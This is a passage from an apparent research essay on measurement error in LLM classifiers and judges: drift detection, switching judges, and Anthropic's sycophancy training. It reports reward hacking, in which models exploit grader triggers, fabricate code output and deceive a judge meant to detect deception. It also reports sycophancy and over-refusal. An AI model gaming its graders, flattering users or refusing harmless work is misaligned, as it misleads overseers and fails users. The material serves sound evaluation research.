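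| | Conversations | True prevalence | False positive rate | Flagged | Corrected with the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 800,000 | 0.10% | 0.05% | 0.14% | 0.04% |
| Other languages | 200,000 | 0.10% | 0.30% | 0.39% | 0.32% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.19% | 0.10% |

The corrected total is exactly right, but the correction subtracts too much from the English count and too little from the other. This increases a false difference between the groups from 2.8 times to about seven times.

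In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance document this problem in 1.25 million comments on news articles. Claude Haiku called 12% of harmless comments toxic when they did not contain "you", but 51% when they contained it or a related word at least four times. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. Deeper replies address other people more often, so toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of replies according to Haiku's labels, but fell by 0.12 points according to the human labels.

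The usual way to correct a trend is to divide it by recall minus the false positive rate, which is about 0.46 here. This works when error rates are constant, because constant error rates only shrink a real trend. But Haiku's trend came almost entirely from errors that became more common with depth, so the correction enlarged a mostly false trend to 2.02 points. Rewriting "you" as "they" in a sample of the comments removed about two thirds of the false trend.

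The problem occurred across models and trends. Yue and Vance simulated the correction for 471 combinations of classifier, dataset and trend, each time using 2,000 randomly chosen human labels. In 89% of the combinations, the 95% interval contained the human result less than 90% of the time. Where the correction could be calculated, it moved the estimate further from the human result more than half the time.

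This bias may not affect chatbot conversations much. In one set of these conversations, Haiku flagged harmless messages containing "you" no more often than others, although it did flag those with three or more such words more often. Most harmless messages in the set address the other party anyway. Other features of a conversation, such as its language, its length, or whether it is a role-play, could still cause errors that vary with content.

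Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for each group, correcting each group's count and then combining the corrected counts. In the example above, this would give 0.10% for both language groups. Researchers would need to know which features affect the errors, and they would need many more labels. A margin of ±0.07 points required 10,000 labeled harmless conversations for one group, so the same margin in each of ten languages would require about 100,000.

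Yue and Vance's alternative does not require knowing what causes the errors. The researchers choose comments for human labelling according to how much each could affect the trend, which favours those at the very top or bottom of a discussion. They then use the known selection probabilities to correct the classifier's predictions. In simulations, about 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's false trend. A chatbot study using this method to compare short and long conversations would label more of the very short and very long ones.

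## Telling a changed classifier from changed conversations

Error rates can vary over time as well as between groups. Suppose 0.1% of conversations involve suicide risk and a judge catches 90% of them. If its false positive rate rises from 0.05% to 0.10%, the reported rate rises from 0.14% to 0.19%, an apparent increase of 36%, even though suicide risk is no more common.

Three kinds of change, or drift, can move a reported rate:

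- The company replaces the judge model or edits its prompt, or a supplier updates the model without notice.
- The conversations change because new users arrive, people raise new subjects, or they describe old subjects in new words.
- The company revises the definition, for example by deciding to count fiction about suicide.

The false positive rate can double even if the judge stays the same. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.6% of harmless role-plays and 0.02% of other harmless conversations. If role-plays grow from 5% of traffic to 14%, the overall rate goes from 0.05% to 0.10%. The next table compares this with other causes of the same rise:

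| Cause of the rise from 0.14% to 0.19% | True prevalence afterwards | Precision (64% before) | Flags when the judge rescores old conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new judge makes more false flags | 0.10% | 47% | More |
| Role-plays become more common | 0.10% | 47% | Same |
| Suicide risk becomes more common | 0.16% | 74% | Same |
| The company broadens the definition | 0.10% by the old definition, 0.16% by the new | 47% by the old definition, 74% by the new | More |

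Rescoring old conversations can reveal a change in the classifier, and having people read newly flagged conversations can show whether the additional flags are correct. Readers of a company's statistics will know that it has revised its definition only if it tells them.

### The same text with new scores

Unannounced updates to Perspective API, a Google service that scores text for toxicity, can change its scores considerably. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored about 99,000 short texts that the service had first scored before September 2020. The number rated toxic fell 46%, from 21,744 to 11,676. Rescoring also moved one language model from 35th to 23rd place in a benchmark that ranks models by toxicity. The researchers recommended keeping a control set of texts and rescoring it whenever the benchmark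 adds a model.

Google had good reason to retrain Perspective API's classifier, since slurs and coded language change. But it did so without version numbers or a full record of changes, as Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*. The service will close on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, nobody will be able to run it alongside a replacement. Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million texts, so researchers can still compare a new classifier with the old one on those texts.

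### A test that people can check at any time

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses a control set as a continuous test. In the paper, a language-model judge rates the quality of a product's responses. If the ratings fall, either the product has got worse or the judge has become stricter. To tell these apart, Li sets aside 200 human-rated items, the anchors, before monitoring begins. After every five new items, the current judge rescores one randomly chosen anchor. The anchors and their human ratings stay fixed, so a lasting change in the gap between the judge's ratings and the human ones must come from the judge.

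The test is a series of bets that the gap has changed. A program starts with an imaginary stake of 1. To test whether the judge has become stricter, it multiplies the stake after each rescored anchor by

1 + λ × (original average gap − new gap),

where the gap is the judge's rating minus the human rating. The size of the bet, λ (lambda), depends only on earlier results, and a cap on it keeps the stake from going below zero. If the original gap averaged 0.05, the new one is −0.15 and λ is 0.5, the stake grows by 10%. A second series bets that the judge has become more lenient.

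If the judge has not changed, the multiplier averages 1, so no betting strategy can make the stake grow on average. By Ville's inequality, a stake that starts at 1 has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100. Li runs ten series, one for each combination of five quality criteria and two directions, and raises an alarm if any stake reaches 100. The total chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 10%, however often someone looks at the results.

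A separate monitor watches the ratings of new items. Li combines the two alarms as follows:

- If neither goes off, the rule reports no change.
- If the anchor alarm goes off first, or within a set number of items after the main alarm, the rule blames the judge.
- If the main alarm goes off and the anchor alarm does not follow within that window, the rule blames the product.

The window is necessary because a stricter judge lowers the ratings of new items too, and the main alarm may go off first.

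### What Li's experiments found

Li tested the method on ratings of chatbot responses and of summaries. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, with the change coming after the first 300. One change replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. Another kept the same model but added an instruction to reserve the top mark for flawless work.

| | Chatbot responses | Summaries |
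|---|---|---|
| Model change detected | 60 of 60 runs | 50 of 60 runs |
| Stricter prompt correctly blamed on the judge | 110 of 120 runs | 120 of 120 runs |
| False alarms with no change, anchor test | 3% of streams | 3% of streams |
| False alarms with no change, conventional rolling test | 75% of streams | 67% of streams |

The conventional test compares a recent window of anchor scores with the original average and raises an alarm if the difference is significant at the 5% level. A 5% risk of a false alarm is reasonable for one test, but this one is repeated after each of the roughly 240 rescored anchors in the stream. Even 27 independent tests would give a 75% chance of at least one false alarm. Page–Hinkley, an older method that Li tuned to limit false alarms, avoided this problem but detected the model change in only 8% of the chatbot runs.

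The anchor test is unreliable with too few anchors. With 50 anchors and one rescored every 20 items, the test detected the model change in only 4 of 60 runs. When Li artificially made the judge much harsher, the rule, using the same small anchor set, wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs.

The 60 runs are random versions of the same model change, so they do not show how reliably the test would detect other updates. The rule never attributed that change to the product, partly because the main monitor detects only falling ratings and the new model tended to give higher ones. The stricter prompt was a harder test. In half of its 120 runs, the product had also got worse, and Li counts attributing the problem to the judge as correct in those runs because a changed judge makes the main alarm unreliable. When only the judge had changed, the rule was right in 57 of 60 chatbot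 runs.

Li's test tracks average scores, which can hide other changes. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had three pairs of older and newer models score research proposals. The newer models were not reliably stricter. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a specific explanation for each one. If a company had selected the top 30%, 59% of its selection would have changed. Another new model looked stricter on the anchors, but the difference was only about a third as large on a broader set of proposals and could have been due to chance.

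Zhang and Yang propose running a check of about 200 judge calls before a company switches judges. If the new judge does not distinguish between items, the company should not use it. If it ranks items differently from the old judge, the company should rescore its old items. If all the scores have only shifted, converting them is enough. For tags, the equivalent check is to compare the two judges' tags on each conversation, because the judges can flag the same share of conversations but disagree about which ones.

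### Anchors for rare tags

Li's judge rated general response quality, so a new model or prompt could shift many anchor scores at once. A judge of rare ethical tags, however, leaves almost every conversation unflagged both before and after such a change. If its false positive rate rose to 0.10%, it would still have an 82% chance of flagging none of 200 harmless anchors. Rescoring the same 200 repeatedly would add little information.

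Detecting a change does not require human labels, so a much larger set may be practical. Li's test compares the average gap between the new judge's scores and the frozen human ratings with the original gap, so the human ratings cancel out and only the change in the judge's scores remains. A company could therefore store the old judge's tags on thousands of conversations and see which ones the new judge changes. If the new judge kept all the old flags and added false ones at a rate of 0.05%, about 16,000 harmless conversations would give an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference. Running the old judge twice would show how many tags change by chance. People would still have to read the conversations whose tags changed to find out which judge was right.

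A smaller set could consist of difficult harmless conversations, such as those involving novels about suicide or jokes about dying of embarrassment. A company could detect many changes sooner with this set but could not use it to estimate the false positive rate on ordinary traffic. The set would also need ethically sensitive conversations, because harmless ones cannot show a fall in recall.

### What anchors cannot reveal

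Li's rule is to attribute a rise in the reported rate to the product when the anchor results stay the same. For a chatbot company, stable anchor results would mean only that the judge had probably not changed. They would not distinguish a real increase in suicide risk from an increase in role-plays that the judge misclassifies as suicide risk.

New slang can cause the opposite problem. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) examined 1,755 potentially harmful videos from teenagers' feeds on the Chinese apps Douyin and Kwai. At least 11% used coded language, including everyday phrases such as "roller skating". *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes how people who promote eating disorders invent new terms when platforms ban old ones, or adopt innocent tags such as "#edsheeran" that platforms cannot easily ban.

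If 11% of users at risk of suicide began using a term that the judge always missed, the judge's recall would fall from 90% to 80%, but its recall on older anchors would stay at 90%. The reported rate would fall only from 0.14% to 0.13%, which a company could easily mistake for good news. Chatbot users usually have less reason to evade detection than people posting videos, but the Ash user who wrote about self-harm in a private code shows that it can happen.

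Anchors can also become outdated if people's understanding of a category changes. Li recommends relabelling them from time to time, which creates a new baseline. Li's anchors pool all topics, so they are less likely to reveal a change that affects only one topic, such as eating disorders.

### Fresh human labels every week

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix checks the LLM judges that review short explanations of why it recommends a film or show. During a five-week test, people labelled about 300 new explanations a week. Netflix favoured newer titles and sampled explanations that the judge had accepted at once, accepted after revision or rejected. At least three people labelled each explanation, and the majority label became the reference.

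Netflix raises an alert if the judge performs more than two standard deviations below the average human rater. If three raters matched the majority on 85%, 90% and 95% of items, the judge would need at least 80% to avoid an alert. This allows for weeks when the material is difficult for everyone. But a standard deviation from only three raters is imprecise, and a vague guideline that makes raters disagree also lowers the score the judge needs.

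The test produced no alerts, so it did not show whether the system would catch a failing judge. But the reviewers found problems that the agreement scores missed, such as comparisons between stand-up comedians from very different cultural backgrounds. An anchor set chosen before the test might not have contained such cases.

If a category's prevalence is 0.1%, a weekly sample of 300 random conversations would contain no true cases in about three weeks out of four. Reviewing 300 randomly chosen flags, however, would easily distinguish a precision of 64% from 47% or 74%, which would show whether most of the additional flags in the first example were false. It would not reveal cases the classifier misses because of new slang.

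### Why repairing a judge can cause new errors

A company might respond to falling agreement by rewriting the judge's prompt. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) tested automatic ways to do this on customer-service conversations that people had rated for bias, toxicity and personalisation. They kept the judge model the same but abruptly changed the mix of highly and poorly rated conversations partway through.

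All 12 set-ups lost some of their advantage over the original prompt after the change. In one case, the repaired prompt's error was 58% lower than the original's before the change and 12% higher immediately after it. Further repairs brought the error to 25% below the original's. This suggests that the earlier repairs had fitted the prompt too closely to the earlier conversations, though Kleinkop and colleagues did not establish the cause. Recovery would probably be slower in practice, because the experiment supplied human ratings immediately.

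Kleinkop and colleagues also warn that fixing one kind of error can break cases that used to work. They cite *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026), in which one model's passes fell from 26 of 30 to 9 after general rules were added to a prompt for answering questions from documents. That was an application prompt, not a judge prompt, but rerunning cases that were previously handled correctly is sensible for both. The company should do this with the judge after every repair.

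Frequent repairs to a classifier also make a trend hard to interpret, since each repair creates a new classifier. A company could use an updated classifier to find people at risk and a frozen one for the published trend. The frozen classifier would still need fresh human checks, because the conversations would keep changing.

### Changing judges for a rare category

Before retiring a judge, a company should run it and its replacement on the same conversations. Suppose it does this with a million conversations and gets these results. In practice, it would have to estimate the last column from human labels:

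| | Conversations | True cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges flag | 1,200 | 850 |
| Only the old judge flags | 200 | 50 |
| Only the new judge flags | 700 | 50 |
| Neither flags | 997,900 | 50 |

People should first label the 900 disagreements without knowing which judge flagged each conversation. They would find that each judge caught 50 cases the other missed, but the new one made 500 more false flags. That might be enough to reject the new judge. A newer model is not necessarily more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found no significant improvement in any of nine comparisons between consecutive MiniMax releases.

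Researchers cannot estimate either judge's precision or recall from the disagreements alone. The FDA, which regulates medical tests in the United States, says that they must also check at least some of the cases on which two tests agree. In the example, people could label 300 of the 1,200 conversations that both judges flagged. They would find about 212 true cases, which implies a precision of about 64% for the old judge and 47% for the new one.

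These labels also show that the two judges have the same recall, since each caught about 900 true cases. *Screening for Cervical Cancer Precursors With p16/Ki-67 Dual-Stained Cytology* compared tests in a similar way, by following up only women with at least one positive result. But as in the Ash audit, that recall can't be measured until people check unflagged conversations. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* describes the same limit for pairs of medical tests. The cervical study assumed that almost no women with three negative results had the disease. It would be risky to assume that two language models together miss almost no true cases.

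People should therefore also label some conversations that neither judge flagged, giving more weight to those that a different classifier rates as risky. The company should also check for technical differences. Yang and colleagues describe a system that treated some unreadable answers as a vote for the first option. If a tagging system treated unreadable answers as "not flagged", a new model that formatted its answers differently could lower the number of flagged conversations even if it judged them all correctly.

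If the definition and the model change at the same time, the company should also run the new model with the old definition to separate the effects of the two changes. The company also needs to redo its anchor and reference labels under the new definition, or correct tags will look like mistakes.

The next step is to relabel past conversations with the new judge, so that one judge covers the whole period, as in Anthropic's analysis of the rise in Claude feedback data. If privacy rules require the company to delete most conversations, it could, with users' permission, keep a random sample from each month.

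If the old conversations no longer exist, the company can convert the old rates to make them comparable with the new ones. US health statisticians do this when the rules for classifying causes of death change. CDC's *Comparability ratio* describes how they coded the same deaths under the old and new rules and divided the new count by the old. The ratio was 0.70 for influenza and pneumonia and 1.58 for Alzheimer's disease. Without this adjustment, the rule change would have looked like a large fall in deaths from influenza and pneumonia and a large rise in deaths from Alzheimer's.

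In the example, the ratio is 1,900 / 1,400, or 1.36. But this ratio would not apply to every earlier month, because false flags do not fall in proportion to true cases. If the true prevalence had once been 0.05%, the ratio would have been 1.53. The CDC similarly warns that its ratios may not suit particular age, race or sex groups. Errors also accumulate over successive conversions. If each conversion had an independent margin of error of 10%, four in a row would have a margin of about 20%. A company might change judges several times a year, while the cause-of-death rules change every 10 to 20 years.

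Finally, the company should mark the break in its published series and give both judges' rates for the overlap period, along with the model versions, prompts and definitions. OpenAI warns that later measurements may not be comparable, but two rates for the same week would show readers how much the judges differed.

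## Anthropic's use of tagged guidance conversations in training Claude

Tagging errors in a published count mislead its readers. If a company also uses the tags to decide what to train a chatbot on, the same errors can change how the chatbot behaves. Anthropic's April 2026 guidance study covers every step from tagging conversations to testing the models it trained afterwards.

### From a million conversations to a training target

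Anthropic sampled 1 million Claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. A classifier identified 37,657 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, excluding requests for facts or general opinions. The often-quoted 6% is a share of the 639,000, so someone who talks to Claude every day counts no more than someone who tried it once.

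Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified the conversations into nine domains by their most prominent topic. The largest were health and wellness (27%), career (26%), relationships (12%) and personal finance (11%). It also judged whether Claude had been sycophantic, meaning it agreed with or praised the user too much. The criteria were whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly.

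Claude was sycophantic in 9% of all guidance conversations, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic chose relationships as the training target because that topic had the most sycophantic conversations in total. Based on these percentages, about 1,100 sycophantic conversations were about relationships, or a third of the study's total.

That choice would probably still be justified if the grader made a fair number of errors. Suppose it catches 90% of sycophantic responses and wrongly flags 5% of the others. More than half of the flags across all domains would then be false, but only about 15% of those in relationships. This assumes that the grader has the same error rates in every domain, which is doubtful. When a user describes a violent partner and Claude agrees that the partner is in the wrong, the agreement may be justified. A grader that treats any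 agreement with a one-sided story as sycophancy would overstate the rate of sycophancy most in conversations about relationships.

Anthropic acknowledges that the graders may miscategorise conversations. Staff revised the prompts and checked a small subset of the results by hand, using conversations that people had shared through the feedback button. The post does not report the size of that subset, the rate of agreement, any precision or recall, or whether anyone checked the final prompts on fresh conversations. For its 2025 study of emotional conversations, Anthropic had published agreement rates for three of its classifiers.

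### How much pushback explains

To decide what the training should address, Anthropic looked for causes of sycophancy in relationship advice and focused on pushback from users. People pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other domains. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without.

These averages explain very little of the difference between domains. Multiplying the six-point difference in pushback by the nine-point difference in sycophancy gives only about half a percentage point, while the gap between relationships and the other domains is about 18 points. Pushback could have a much stronger effect in relationship conversations than elsewhere, but the published figures do not show that. Part of the difference between 18% and 9% may also come from the grading criteria, since Claude can fail to hold its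 position under challenge only in conversations where someone pushes back.

### From patterns to invented scenarios

Anthropic identified ways of pushing back on Claude that tended to produce sycophantic responses, such as criticising its first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail. It used these to write synthetic scenarios about relationships. Claude wrote two responses to each scenario, and a separate instance of Claude graded how well they followed Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants it to behave. Anthropic used this training for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest models. The post does not give the number of scenarios, the version of Claude that graded the responses or any comparison of its grades with human ones.

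Using patterns instead of conversations gives some protection against wrong tags, because one misclassified conversation is unlikely to produce a pattern. A group of similar mistakes could produce one, and the way researchers phrase their questions can cause such mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), which covers work with outside research groups, warns that Claude will find a fault in every conversation if the prompt requires one, even where Claude behaved well. It recommends allowing the answer "nothing notable" or first filtering the conversations with a separate classifier. In the same project, Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of the University of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had made them misleading.

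Missed cases are harder to notice because they don't appear in the training data. The guidance definition uses examples such as "Should I…?" and "What do I do about…?", but someone might describe a painful quarrel without ever asking a question. Suppose half of all guidance conversations contain no question, and the classifier catches 40% of these and 90% of the rest. Conversations without a question would then make up only 31% of those selected. If the classifier caught none of them, no pattern specific to them could reach the training scenarios, however many Anthropic wrote. The nine domains covered 98% of conversations, but only of those the classifier had already selected.

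### Active learning and what replaced it

Before language-model judges were available, a company that wanted a classifier for a rare category first had to find enough examples to train it. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for its moderation classifier. OpenAI used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose the next examples for people to label.

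In a test of active learning, the researchers started with 6,000 labelled examples from public data. In each of three rounds, they scored 500,000 samples of real traffic and chose about 2,000 for labelling. They chose some at random, some with high scores, and some with scores close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. Active learning raised the share of chosen examples that involved self-harm from 0.09% under random sampling alone to 1.85%, or from about two self-harm examples per round to about 37.

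Cases that the classifier scores very low can enter the sample only through its random part. For the quality checks, auditors reviewed ten examples in each category that labellers had marked as undesired and ten that the classifier had scored above 50%. This was much better than measuring overall agreement, but it left a similar gap because it could not reveal cases that both the labellers and the classifier had missed.

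Markov and colleagues also tested how well synthetic examples could substitute for real ones. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision across levels of recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. For self-harm, adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples to public data raised the area from 0.063 to 0.086. Adding 60,000 labelled samples of real traffic then raised it to 0.621. Many of the synthetic examples may have targeted other weaknesses, such as bias against particular groups, and current models write far more realistic text. The result is still a reason to test whether training on invented scenarios works on real conversations, as Anthropic tried to do.

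Language-model judges have removed much of the need for active learning because a judge can start from a written definition. The classifier in the guidance study could be applied to all 639,000 conversations without thousands of labelled examples. But people still have to find rare cases to check the judge. Meta, which classifies data fields for privacy, deliberately collects rare sensitive items, borderline ones, harmless ones that look sensitive, and ones with conflicting evidence.

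### False flags and too much caution

A company that trains directly on flagged conversations is less protected from wrong tags than one that trains on patterns. In the first suicide-risk example, precision was 8%, so 9,200 of 10,000 flagged conversations would be ordinary. If the company paired all 10,000 with a response that gently asks about suicidal thoughts and offers a helpline, most of the training examples would give that response to novelists, nurses and people who say a deadline is killing them. The model would learn to treat them all as being at risk.

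Guidance is much more common than suicide risk, so its tag is probably more precise. If the classifier had 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, about 84% of the 37,657 conversations would be correctly tagged.

The same kind of imbalance can cause a classifier to mislabel harmless text. Markov and colleagues found that their classifier could label the phrase "all immigrants" by itself as hateful. Of the 21 training examples that contained the phrase, 17 were hateful. The labels were correct, but there were too few harmless examples for the classifier to learn to distinguish them from the hateful ones.

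Safety training can cause excessive refusals for a similar reason. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) trained open models to refuse toxic prompts. The two larger models then resisted more than 90% of attacks, but their refusal rate on harmless prompts that looked toxic rose above 20%. The refusals appear to have spread from toxic prompts to harmless ones with similar wording, even though the training pairs were not false flags. A training set with thousands of false flags would probably make this worse.

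Adding harmless examples helps only if they resemble the difficult cases. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) compared Alpaca, a general collection of harmless instructions, with harmless prompts built from phrases in the toxic training data. Models trained with Alpaca still refused too often, while models trained with the matched prompts balanced safety and usefulness much better.

If people correct the labels on the 9,200 ordinary conversations and write normal responses to them, those conversations could serve as examples of what the classifier confuses with suicide risk. Reading all 10,000 conversations at three minutes each would take 500 hours.

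Excessive caution is avoidable. Anthropic reported in an earlier post on protecting users that Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 0.075% of harmless requests on subjects such as suicide prevention research. These requests were invented single messages, which may be easier to recognise as harmless than a long conversation with a distressed person.

### When the grader rewards the wrong response

Even if the scenarios are right, the grader may score the worse response higher. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to a prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies on the effects of grader mistakes and conclude that the kind of mistake matters more than how often it occurs.

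A grader's random mistakes mainly slow learning. In a simple model of training, they multiply the learning signal by the share of good responses the grader approves minus the share of bad ones it approves. A grader that approves 80% of good responses and 10% of bad ones leaves 70% of the signal. Some models can tolerate many such mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which one model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test with the rewards reversed on 40% of training questions and 75.9% with every reward correct. Another model's performance collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed.

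Mistakes that a model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on arithmetic problems, where they knew every correct answer, and added particular faults to the grader. The table gives their results for two of these faults, along with one from an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, all as reported by Gupta and Joshi:

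| Fault in the grader | Result of training |
|---|---|
| None (arithmetic) | 85.6% of answers correct |
| Approves any response containing "Certainly" (arithmetic) | 64.3% correct |
| Approves any response containing "python" (arithmetic) | 0.6% correct |
| Language-model judge approves empty openings such as "Thought Process:" | 94% of responses consisted of that phrase |

When the trigger was "Certainly", the model added the word at the beginning and mostly kept reasoning properly. It learned to write something that looked like computer code and made up the output when the trigger was "python". Egashira and colleagues found that the grader's error rate at the start of training did not predict the damage. Complete collapse was possible even when the initial false positive rate was very low, because training made the responses that triggered the fault more common.

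A guidance grader could have a similar fault, such as a tendency to approve any response that includes "I'm only hearing one side of this". If 2% of responses contain the sentence before training, a check on a few hundred responses might not reveal the problem. During training, the sentence could spread to most conversations, including those in which someone describes being beaten and needs help leaving, while the grader's scores rose steadily.

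These experiments cannot show how likely this is for relationship advice, which usually lacks the correct answers that arithmetic has. Medical advice is a closer comparison. In a study by Mahmoud and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi review, a weak judge scored responses against a list of criteria. As training went on, the share of newly credited criteria that the responses did not meet grew from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge prevented this trend, but judges who did not use the list still preferred the original model's responses on 78% of prompts. A stronger judge therefore does not make up for criteria that describe the wrong thing.

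In guidance conversations, the criteria could reward disagreement too much. Anthropic trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to push back more and found that this could feel excessive to users. It assessed a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, as markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but qualified this with a remark about "wet blanket" responses.

### A test built from earlier failures

To test the new models, Anthropic selected feedback conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. It gave the new model part of each conversation, presented Claude's side as the model's own writing, and graded the model's next response. This technique, called prefilling, makes the test harder because Claude tends to stay consistent with what it has apparently said. In relationship conversations, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Both new models were also less sycophantic across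 guidance conversations as a whole.

Conversations chosen for a bad result tend to score better when measured again, because an extreme result is partly due to chance. This is called regression to the mean. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 responses are truly sycophantic, and a grader catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 800 sycophantic responses and 450 good ones. If it graded the same 1,250 responses again with new, independent errors, it would flag only about 660 of them, so the flagged rate would fall from 100% to 53% without any change in the responses.

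Chance also affects what a model writes. Suppose an old model is sycophantic half of the time in 1,000 difficult conversations and 5% of the time in 9,000 easier ones, which is 9.5% overall. A perfect grader selects the roughly 950 conversations in which it was sycophantic. The next table shows what happens when different models answer those conversations again, ignoring the effect of prefilling. Every model in it is sycophantic in 9.5% of all 10,000 conversations, so none is better than another:

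| Responses | Sycophantic in the selected conversations |
|---|---|
| Old model's original responses | 100% |
| Old model answers again | 29% |
| New model, half of its difficult conversations are the same | 18% |
| New model, none of its difficult conversations are the same | 7% |

Comparing a new model with the original responses would be badly misleading. Anthropic appears to have avoided this error by running the old model again, since the published comparison includes Opus 4.6 and the chart's caption describes prefilling the models being compared. But the post does not directly state whether Opus 4.6 wrote new responses to the same conversations, or which older models wrote the originals.

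Even with a fresh baseline, the third row shows a spurious fall of more than a third. The selection favours conversations that the old model finds difficult and omits those that only the new model finds difficult. If Opus 4.6 wrote some of the originals, the test has this bias against it. Prefilling could add to the bias, since Opus 4.6 would be continuing text in its own style. Models from one company probably share many weaknesses, which would reduce the bias, and the halving may well be mostly real. A sample chosen without regard to how any model had responded would show whether it is.

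Anthropic had used both kinds of sample before. In a prefilled test on suicide and self-harm, which used conversations where older models had sometimes responded badly, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time and Opus 4.1 did so 36% of the time. For sycophancy, Anthropic used a broad set of old conversations that it had not filtered for bad responses. Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately in 10% of these and Haiku 4.5 in 37%, but these low scores are hard to interpret because some of the conversations may have needed no correction. In simulated conversations, however, both models scored at least 70% lower for sycophancy than Opus 4.1. The choice of test can greatly affect how large an improvement looks, and even which model looks best.

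Anthropic does not say how much of the improvement came from the new training data, since many other things changed between the models. Comparing two models that differ only in whether they were trained on the relationship scenarios would measure the data's effect.

### Separate graders and a human-labelled test set

If a company uses the same grader to select conversations, score responses during training and report the results, none of these steps will reveal what the grader misses. Suppose a chatbot is openly sycophantic in 7% of conversations and subtly so in another 3%, for instance by leaving out an awkward fact, and the grader detects only the open kind. Training halves the open kind to 3.5%, but the subtle kind rises to 5% because the model learns that it isn't penalised. The company reports a 50% improvement, but the true rate has fallen by only 15%, from 10% to 8.5%.

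Using different graders at each stage makes this less likely. The grader that selects test conversations should not score the new responses, or its random errors will produce the regression described above. The grader used in training should not produce the reported results, because the model has learned to score well with it. In the guidance study, Sonnet 4.5 classified the conversations and "a separate instance of Claude" graded the training responses. A separate instance does not see the earlier conversation, but if it runs the same model, it has the same blind spots. The post does not identify the grader for the final test.

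Meta separates these jobs more strictly in its privacy system. People decide the reference labels, and the system never adds the model's labels to them automatically. The classifier's developers can change its prompts and rules quickly, but must test each change against the human labels. A larger model, deliberately different from the classifier, checks the classifier's decisions by majority vote across three prompts, though the votes are not independent. If quality falls in two or more rounds in a row, the system stops making changes until people have investigated.

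Responses that fool one grader can also fool another. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a model trained against one judge also learned to deceive the stronger judge meant to detect the deception. They recommend measuring a grader's errors on the trained model's own responses at the start and end of training, and separately naming the grader that produced the final results. For guidance conversations, this requires human labels at both points, because labels on the old model's responses cannot show what the new one has learned to exploit.

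The test doesn't need many labels. If the old model is sycophantic in 40% of the test conversations and the new one in 20%, about 80 responses from each give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 9% and 4.5%, the same chance requires about 480 from each. The people labeling the responses should not know which model wrote them, and nobody should use their labels to adjust the graders. The user should be right in some of the conversations, because otherwise a model that contradicted everyone would get a perfect score. Anthropic could run this test on feedback conversations, which its staff may already read.
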